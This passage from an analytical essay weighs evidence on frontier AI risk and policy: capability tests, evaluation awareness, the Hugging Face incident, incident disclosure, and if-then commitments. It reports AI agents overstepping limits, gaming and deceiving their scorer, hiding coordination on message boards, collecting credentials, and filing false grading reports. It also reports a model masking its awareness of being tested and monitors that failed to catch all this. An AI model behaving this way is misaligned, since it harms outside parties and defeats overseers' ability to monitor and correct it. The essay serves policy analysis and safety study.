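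The result also went out of date within weeks. In May, a newer version completed the same takeover in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With ten attempts, chance could explain the rise from three successful takeovers to six, but the success on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely.

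In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models now matter to national strategy. The institute's tests support his view of the model's skill and are strong evidence that Anthropic did not invent that skill for publicity. But they do not measure how much damage an attacker could do to a country's defended networks, so they do not justify "beyond doubt".

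### The HAWK finding

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a result on 28 July that outsiders could check. Mythos Preview, working with a researcher for 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of the keys in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes are used to prove that a message is genuine, and HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review.

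*Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) recounts how HAWK's designers helped to verify the model's attack and withdrew the scheme. They had good reason to look for a mistake in the attack, so their confirmation is stronger evidence than a score that Anthropic gives its own model. Anthropic chose which success to publish, but one verified attack is enough to show that the model could find it with expert guidance.

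The finding is weaker evidence of immediate danger. Anthropic said the work did not affect any system in use. The work also required an expert's guidance and a large computing budget. Those requirements would deter an ordinary criminal more than a government.

The work also shows how easily a test can understate an ability. Willison (2026) highlighted the prompts the researchers published for HAWK and for a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. In one, they complained that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". They kept pressing the model to look for something new. A tester who had asked only once might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

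Scoring such work can also be slow. The Hacker News (2026) reported that two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct. As models attempt harder problems, testers may have to decide whether a model is safe to release before anyone has finished checking its answers.

### When a model recognises the test

Elicitation becomes harder if a model can tell that it is being tested. In a capability test, this awareness can only make a model look weaker, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks. A working attack on HAWK therefore shows that the model has the ability, but a low score is less reliable because the model may have held back.

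A model can look safer in behavioural tests if it recognises that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who looked only for open remarks about being tested would have thought that evaluation awareness was falling when it had risen.

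In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports its test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This does not show that the model was sure it was being tested or that it changed its behaviour. The figure would be less worrying if the model suspected a test almost as often during ordinary work, because its suspicion would then be a poor guide to whether it was being tested.

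Even so, a model that suspects a test in 96% of trials gives testers very little evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no misbehaviour. If the model never suspected a test, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time in situations like those tested. If it suspected a test in 960 of the trials, only 40 remain, and the limit rises to about 7%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without the testers detecting it.

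More trials of the same kind would add useful evidence only slowly. Apollo Research (2026), whose business is testing AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's inner workings. Evaluators could then suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the model behaves differently. Researchers used a version of this method on Mythos Preview. Apollo would benefit from greater access, but its argument is sound, because a model's behaviour alone cannot show whether it would act the same way if it did not recognise the test.

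### Companies that grade their own models

Developers run many of these tests themselves. They know their models best and can switch off safeguards, but they also choose the scenario, how hard to try to draw out the capability, and what to compare the model with. Each choice can change the result, even if the developer reports every number accurately.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial of biological uplift that helped inform the release of its model Beam. Participants had five hours to write a plan and did not know which model they were using. The report states that the trial included no laboratory work and that its result was not statistically significant.

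The comparison group had Kimi K3, another developer's model, instead of only the internet. This is a reasonable way to measure what Beam adds to the models people can already use. But it can hide small increases in risk that add up over a series of models, which a second comparison group with only a search engine would reveal.

Outsiders often cannot check such choices because companies leave too much out of their reports. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues cite a review of developers' reports on chemical and biological tests, which found that no report met all of the review's reporting standards. Their own study was also largely the work of a developer testing its own model, although it involved outside specialists and graders who did not know which plans had been made with the model's help.

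Amodei has proposed a law requiring qualified third parties to test the most powerful models, including Anthropic's, for cyber, biological and other serious risks. An outside tester is much more useful if it can choose the comparison group and elicitation methods before seeing any results. A tester that only repeats the company's test can catch scoring errors, but it will also reproduce any weakness in the design.

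## Real incidents as evidence

David Sacks objected to the blackmail study partly because nobody had seen such behaviour outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had not planned the attack and did not know about it until it was over, so nobody can say that researchers staged it. It is still unclear how often agents do such things, why these agents did so, and whether more capable agents would do more damage.

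### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws. It left out some of the safeguards in its customers' versions so that it could see the models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. On 8 July some of them began leaving messages for each other. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, which shut the last of them out on 13 July.

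Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible, and they soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

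Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began, and said so publicly a day later.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges earlier signs: in late May, one of the company's teams saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the repairs happened to erase the board. OpenAI then restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing.

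### What the investigators could see

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, interviewed nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment except about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded some of the most important questions, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how the agents' training had led to this behaviour.

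The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These analysts made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts, and may have misled the investigators without being caught. The investigators' count of those agents is probably close, because they traced a random sample of messages back to the senders and found that few senders were missing from their data. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

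### What an unplanned incident settles

Wijk and colleagues understood that the main model was not a model organism, and nobody had revised the test hundreds of times to provoke an attack. The incident is therefore a counterexample to the claim that agents take serious unauthorised actions only when researchers leave them no alternative. It is also what Gupta and colleagues call functional evidence, because the agents broke into a real company.

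The circumstances were still unusual, because the agents had hacking tasks, reduced safeguards and a great deal of computing power. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often customers' agents would do the same, though a better one to models that a company runs internally without those protections.

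The 700 attackers also aren't 700 independent pieces of evidence, because the agents influenced each other. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. This suggests that an agent is very likely to join once such a group exists, but it is weak evidence of how often groups form, because the whole attack is closer to a single observation of that.

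### Cheating, poor security or misalignment

In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denied that the system had run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that its way out was to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than a model developing malicious goals.

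The later investigation supports Woodward's account of the motive. The agents were trying to get a high score, and whenever they discussed falsifying their records, they aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people. But they went beyond what OpenAI asked. Their instructions told them to solve each task only in the intended way, and agents that joined the attack recognised that it was outside their task.

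Other experts blamed OpenAI's security. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, said the company should probably have disconnected its test systems from the outside world altogether. Stephen Casper thought the agents were not well contained or well monitored. OpenAI's account largely supports these criticisms. The company had not applied its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to these tests, and it estimates that its current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

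Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The case for misalignment rests partly on how OpenAI trained the main model. In a training run that contributed to that model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio's similar explanation that if a scoring program misses the cheating, "it pays out anyway", and the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

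This is plausible, but OpenAI says only that the training "may have contributed". To establish the cause, researchers would have to train a similar model without rewarding the cheating and see whether it behaved better.

All three explanations can be true. Training may have made the agents prone to cheat, the impossible tasks gave them a reason to, and weak security gave them the opportunity. The incident is strong evidence of misalignment, but much weaker evidence that the agents wanted to escape human control, since some agents refused to take part and the others were trying to pass a test.

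### Amodei's argument from the incident

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the incident as one of two reasons for slowing AI development. He accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that a group of agents with "a similar level of *misalignment*" and greater capabilities could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

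The argument needs several premises, and the incident supports some much better than others:

| Premise | What the incident contributes |
|---|---|
| Agents will attack outsiders when this seems useful for a task | Strong support, at least without the usual safeguards |
| The problem is not confined to OpenAI | No direct support, because only OpenAI's models took part |
| Agents will be far more capable within a year | Almost nothing |
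| Alignment and safeguards will not improve enough in that time | Evidence that both were inadequate in July 2026 |
| More capable agents would do far more damage | Little, because nobody examined whether these agents would have done worse |

Amodei supports the second premise by disclosing that Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* also describes models from both Anthropic and OpenAI escaping internal tests. Amodei competes with OpenAI and could gain from drawing attention to its failure, but his admission of incidents at his own company makes that motive a less likely explanation for his warning.

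He bases the third premise on how quickly AI is improving, especially at building its own successors. The fourth is harder to judge because OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly, extended its monitoring and begun training models to stop when a task is impossible. If these changes work, next year's agents will be more capable but also less likely to attack. Nobody will know how well the changes work until OpenAI has tried them on stronger models.

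The fifth premise is the weakest. The agents broke into Hugging Face because they thought it would help them pass a test, but taking over the internet would help with very few tasks. OpenAI did find that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. That is a small step towards what Amodei fears.

In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) calls the reaction to the incident absurd and irresponsible. He argues that the agents' behaviour did not emerge by itself and that safety organisations' reports were too dramatic. OpenAI does think the agents' unauthorised communication grew out of training them to work in teams. But a habit that training creates by accident is still unwanted, and other developers who train agents in the same way may get the same result.

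Sharp also points to Amodei's earlier warnings, including the one about GPT-2, and objects that such predictions assume people will be powerless to respond. Many banks, for example, keep backups disconnected from any network, which would help them recover from an attack but not avoid the disruption. Hugging Face shut the attackers out within about two days, but this did not fully test its defences, because a large share of the agents had already stopped running on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not determine.

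Amodei's forecast could still matter to a government that thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose the botnet would cause $300 billion of damage, and a measure costing $1 billion would prevent a third of it. The expected-cost rule then justifies the measure if the botnet's probability is above 1%. The incident is a reason to raise that probability, but it does not show by how much. Tests of whether new models can take over simulated networks would be better evidence about the date, and governments could have the results before March.

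### The incidents that companies disclose

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. In one, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency to finish a task. In another, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit false reports about what it had found. Most cases dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

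An Australian case shows how long it can take for a government to learn of an AI incident. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the response through documents released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but did not tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later, three months after the breach.

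The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it had not seen any personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the website's security to a low fence and said his concern was that nobody had asked the agent to climb it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Agents without the usual safeguards can therefore break into systems even when nobody has given them a hacking task. This is evidence against the view that the Hugging Face attack happened only because of the unusual conditions of hacking tests.

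Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach, so the government depended on OpenAI to report it. Companies do not always report such incidents promptly. In late August, outside researchers found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers and used it as a message board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, says these agents had ordinary web-search tasks and that OpenAI already knew about them. OpenAI told Reuters that the episode was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in its report on that attack.

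OpenAI then promised a system for disclosing such cases. It had signed a European Union code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting incidents, but Constantin (2026) found in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the deadlines did not cover this kind of event.

The number of published cases depends on how hard a company looks and how much it chooses to reveal, as well as on how its agents behave. Suppose one company has 100 incidents, finds 20 of them and publishes them all. Another has 200, also finds 20 and publishes 10. A government that punished companies according to their published cases would penalise the first company more, even though it was more open and had half as many incidents. It would also encourage both companies to look less carefully.

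Delays in finding incidents also distort the trend. The small number of published cases since June may mean that OpenAI's new safeguards are working, or that the company has not yet found the later cases. In October it added four cases from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September.

Public databases can add errors of their own. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. The monitor has two entries for the wiki episode of 2026, one with a starting date of May 2023 and the other placing it in spring 2024, so anyone counting entries would count it as two incidents.

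### What a clean record proves

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind Amodei describes. How reassuring this is depends on how many opportunities there have been for one to happen and whether future opportunities will be similar.

By January 1986, American space shuttles had flown 24 missions without losing a crew, nine of them by *Challenger*. On several flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The night before *Challenger*'s tenth launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working. Managers went ahead, a seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

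The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and lost two crews, a rate of about 1.5%. If that had been the risk on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 70%. Those safe flights were therefore poor evidence of safety, and the damaged seals were a much better guide to the risk.

Statisticians use the rule of three to judge a record with no failures. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The rule works because, with a failure rate of p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After 24 safe flights, the risk of losing the crew could still have been as high as about 12% per flight, or roughly one flight in eight.

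Large numbers of trials can also reassure people too easily. Suppose people run 100 million agent sessions a day, and ten days pass without a disaster. After those billion sessions, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 disasters per billion sessions. Even that low rate would allow a disaster about every three days at 100 million sessions a day.

The rule also assumes that trials are independent and that conditions stay the same, and neither assumption fits AI well. Copies of one model share the same faults, so a billion ordinary sessions may provide no evidence about a situation in which most copies would misbehave. Companies also replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so the safety record of older models may be a poor guide to newer ones, just as *Challenger*'s earlier flights were a poor guide to a launch in colder weather.

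A clean record is evidence against the view that a disaster was very likely by now. If the annual risk had been 50%, the chance of four years without a disaster would have been only about 6%, compared with 96% if the annual risk had been 1%. The record is much weaker evidence against Amodei's warning, because he expects the danger to come from agents more capable than those of 2026.

Near misses provide evidence sooner than disasters because they are more common. Suppose AI agents break into outside systems 20 times a year, and one break-in in 50 causes a disaster. Disasters would then happen about every two and a half years on average, and an official who counted only disasters would have a two-in-three chance of seeing none in the first year. With reports of all 20 break-ins, the official could start working out how bad the next one might be.

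## Deciding in advance which evidence triggers which measure

A company that has just finished an expensive model has an incentive to see evidence against releasing it as weak, and a government that has just had a shock may overreact. Both can limit the problem by deciding beforehand what evidence would make them act. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified measure if specified evidence appears.

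Karnofsky (2024) points out in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* that people can agree to adopt certain safeguards if certain evidence appears, even when they disagree about how close the danger is. Someone who thinks AI will soon help novices build weapons will expect the promise to lead to strict safeguards, while someone who thinks this will never happen will expect to pay for little beyond some tests. In the same way, a couple who disagree about the weather forecast can agree to hold their wedding indoors if it is raining at noon.

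Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He is married to the president of Anthropic, the first company to publish such commitments.

### The parts of a usable commitment

A commitment needs five parts before outsiders can tell whether a company has kept it. Karnofsky's main example, about weapons of mass destruction, illustrates most of them:

- **An observable trigger.** The model could give a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, a better than 10% chance of making and releasing such a weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so the developer also has to say which safer test will stand in for it.
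- **A named judge.** Someone has to decide whether the trigger has been met, preferably someone who does not pay for the measure. Karnofsky hoped that outside auditors would take on part of this job and that regulators would eventually enforce the commitments.
- **A measure.** The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such help, and must store its files where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them.
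- **A deadline.** If safeguards take six months to build and the dangerous ability is four months away, a developer who starts now will be two months late. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the measure applies once tests show the ability is near.
- **A way to lift the measure.** In the example, a developer that cannot meet the security and release conditions must not release or even store the model until it can.

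Karnofsky also allows early voluntary commitments to include an escape clause that frees a company from its promise if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. This makes companies more willing to sign but weakens the promise when competition is fiercest. He adds that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

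### Thresholds on computing power, capability and risk

A trigger can refer to the computing power used to train a model, to what the model can do, or to how much harm it is likely to cause. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts about all three:

| Threshold | Invented or actual example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
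| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ computing operations, as in EU law | Easy to measure, and outsiders can verify it | A poor guide to danger that developers can get round |
| Capability | The model can guide a novice through making a weapon | Closer to the danger itself | Depends on tests that may mislead |
| Estimated risk | The model adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a major attack | States directly how much risk is too much | Nobody has a reliable way to estimate it |

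A government can combine these thresholds, using computing power to choose which models to test and test results to choose the safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended in 2024 that companies use a risk threshold to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. This makes the reasoning explicit without requiring a new risk estimate for every release, but an error in the original estimate will make the capability thresholds wrong too.

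Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part in the autumn of 2024. They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify the thresholds, and that a company should disclose when it has crossed one. They also widely agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable.

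They disagreed about what else computing power should be used for, how to justify a particular threshold, and how many levels there should be. Apart from disclosure, they did not agree on what a company should do after crossing a threshold. The triggers were therefore less controversial than the measures, which are the part that costs money.

The survey is better evidence of how experts would design thresholds than of whether they want them, because it included no direct question about whether thresholds were a suitable tool. Some participants questioned their suitability anyway. Most of the invited experts belonged to a network that advises the OECD on AI policy, so they may have been more comfortable with such tools than other experts.

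### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

In the European Union, companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations have extra duties to assess and reduce serious risks. They can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories define their own risk levels and promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but lets them choose its thresholds. According to Levy and Perl, no major framework for regulating AI states in measurable terms how much risk is acceptable.

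Company frameworks have also differed in how firmly they connect a threshold to a measure. When Karnofsky compared three of them in 2024, OpenAI's framework barred the release of any model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and further development of any whose risk remained "critical". Google DeepMind's framework named dangerous capabilities but let the company choose safeguards case by case. Such a framework has a trigger but no fixed measure, so outsiders can rarely show that the company has broken it.

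For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now sets out what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the usually stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to take alone. For example, if a model can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025. If AI can greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models against theft by well-resourced attackers, including those backed by leading states, but does not promise to reach that standard itself.

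### How Anthropic's commitments changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The revised policy dropped that language. Anthropic (2026) explained the change in unusual detail, and its account shows several ways a commitment can fail.

Some of the triggers and measures were too vague. In 2023 Anthropic left the safeguards for its higher capability levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. It then found that even the capability levels it had defined were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

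Once Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, the results could also no longer show whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act too, but it had a weak case because it was itself uncertain about the risk.

The problem was worse because Anthropic itself judged whether it had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one, because crossing could require a pause. Under the current policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

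Finally, the promise became harder to keep as competition grew. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it could no longer do useful safety research. It also thought that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without government help. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

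Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund, who are more forgiving, point out that the old policy already had an escape clause, at first only for an extreme emergency and later for cases where a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think Anthropic should have corrected the impression that its promise was binding, but that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep.

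They also value what Anthropic added, including a public report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead. But they doubt that admitting unacceptable risk in a report would alarm people as much as pausing would, and they fear that other companies will drop their promises without adding the reports.

Anthropic kept the safeguards it could introduce at reasonable cost and dropped the promise that might have made it fall behind competitors. This is only one company, but it fits the 2024 prediction by Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's revision, that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Voluntary promises therefore seem useful for inexpensive precautions but unreliable for expensive ones.

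The revision also shows that a list of triggers covers only the dangers its writers have in mind. The revision removed the policy's references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but had never been a formal category. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill. No trigger required this, so if the company had not acted, outsiders could not have accused it of breaking a commitment.

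### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

In November 2026, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold applies when AI progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise be, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Progress compounds, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would improve 81-fold at twice the pace.

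Anthropic reported in August that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations were inclined to think it had not. Nobody can measure the speed of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. A commitment therefore needs a rule for borderline results, or the judge will decide them according to preference.

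Anthropic based its November decision on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones. This is sensible because by the time a new model shows that research has sped up, the research is finished. But outsiders cannot easily check an expectation, and Zinner notes that Anthropic had withheld some of its forecasts from the public to avoid helping competitors.

Crossing the threshold does not commit Anthropic to a pause. Its plans include recording all critical AI development, using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and doing ambitious security research. It must also obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers a model this capable and leaves out important information.

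The declaration gives some support to Williams and Freund's point about incentives, since Anthropic admitted to crossing a threshold after making it less burdensome to cross. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives a company strong legal reasons to tell investors about risks, so the policy change may not explain the declaration.

### Amodei's pacing plan

A single company that slows down may simply fall behind, so the costliest proposals involve several companies or countries. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement asking for tools to make this possible, has now gained 1,386 signatures. In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

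- Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, and find ways to verify them.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment. He compares studying misalignment in them to studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

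Most company commitments lack an independent judge, and embedded evaluators would fill that role. They would check whether a company follows its safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI after it happened. Evaluators already inside the company might have noticed the agents' message board in May. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to admit them.

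He bases the idea on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But American supervisors had staff inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it. An evaluator invited by a company also lacks a bank supervisor's legal powers and can do little more than report. Amodei's proposed law would fill that gap by letting the government block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company. Lifland supports this but expects unavoidable disputes over individual decisions, because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature.

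Competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. He also expects any agreement with China to be hard to verify.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack was ad hoc. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

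Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of staying near the front so that rivals copy its safety practices. He argues that the strategy also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate.

### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, the clearest case so far of a company accepting a costly slowdown without an incident to prompt it. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

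This commitment has a measure and a date, but Anthropic is its own judge, and the passage announcing the delay gives no measurable standard for ending it. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be using the time for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. According to another comment, the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as a normal part of the cycle. Evaluators embedded in the company could determine whether the pause changed what it would have done anyway.

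The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's other research and its rivals' work continue during the delay.

This affects e, the term in the expected-cost rule for the share of the loss that a measure prevents. Suppose that postponing dangerous AI by a year would let researchers halve a $1 trillion loss, and that shorter postponements help in proportion. Six weeks would then prevent about 5.8% of the loss, but two and a half days would prevent only about 0.34%. If the measure cost $1 billion, the danger would have to be at least 1.7% likely to justify it for a six-week postponement, but at least 29% likely for two and a half days. Anyone who judges a pause's effect by its length could therefore set the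 evidentiary threshold about 17 times too low.

However, the estimate covers only one of the delay's benefits. Better security could stop someone from stealing the next model, and better alignment could make that model safer, even if neither changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. The delay may also cost well below $1 billion, because Anthropic can use its computers for other work in the meantime. The low figure is a reason to judge the delay mainly by what Anthropic does with the time.

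It also suggests that which activity is restricted matters more than how long the restriction lasts. Lifland predicts that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes for the whole industry, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

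*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar results for superintelligence, but it uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that the waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

None of these measures would gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving lost in fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström wants the car to stop. Stopping would make e much larger, but only if other drivers stopped too, and it would cost far more.

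### Three measures matched to three levels of evidence

To see how a government could combine these parts, suppose it fears that AI agents will take over computers across the internet and cause $300 billion of damage. It considers three measures, and the table shows the share of the damage that each would prevent beyond what the measures above it prevent.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Threshold | Trigger | What reverses it |
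|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators and compulsory incident reports | $30 million | 2% | 0.5% | One company's agents break into an outside system | Two years of reports without another break-in |
| No internet access for new agents without official approval | $3 billion | 30% | 3.3% | A new model takes over a well-defended test network in at least 5 of 10 attempts | Outside testers can no longer get agents past the developers' safeguards |
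| Six-month international halt to research on more capable models | $30 billion | 50% | 20% | Agents with normal safeguards attack outsiders at two companies, and retraining does not stop them | Evaluators confirm that a new training method stops the attacks in unfamiliar situations |

After the break-in, the government puts the probability of the danger at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, which justifies only the evaluators and reports. The government considers the test result five times as likely if the danger is real. This raises the odds to 5 to 99, or about 5%, which justifies the limit on internet access. The repeated attacks are eight times as likely if the danger is real, even after allowing for the earlier evidence. They raise the odds to 40 to 99, or about 29%, which justifies the halt.

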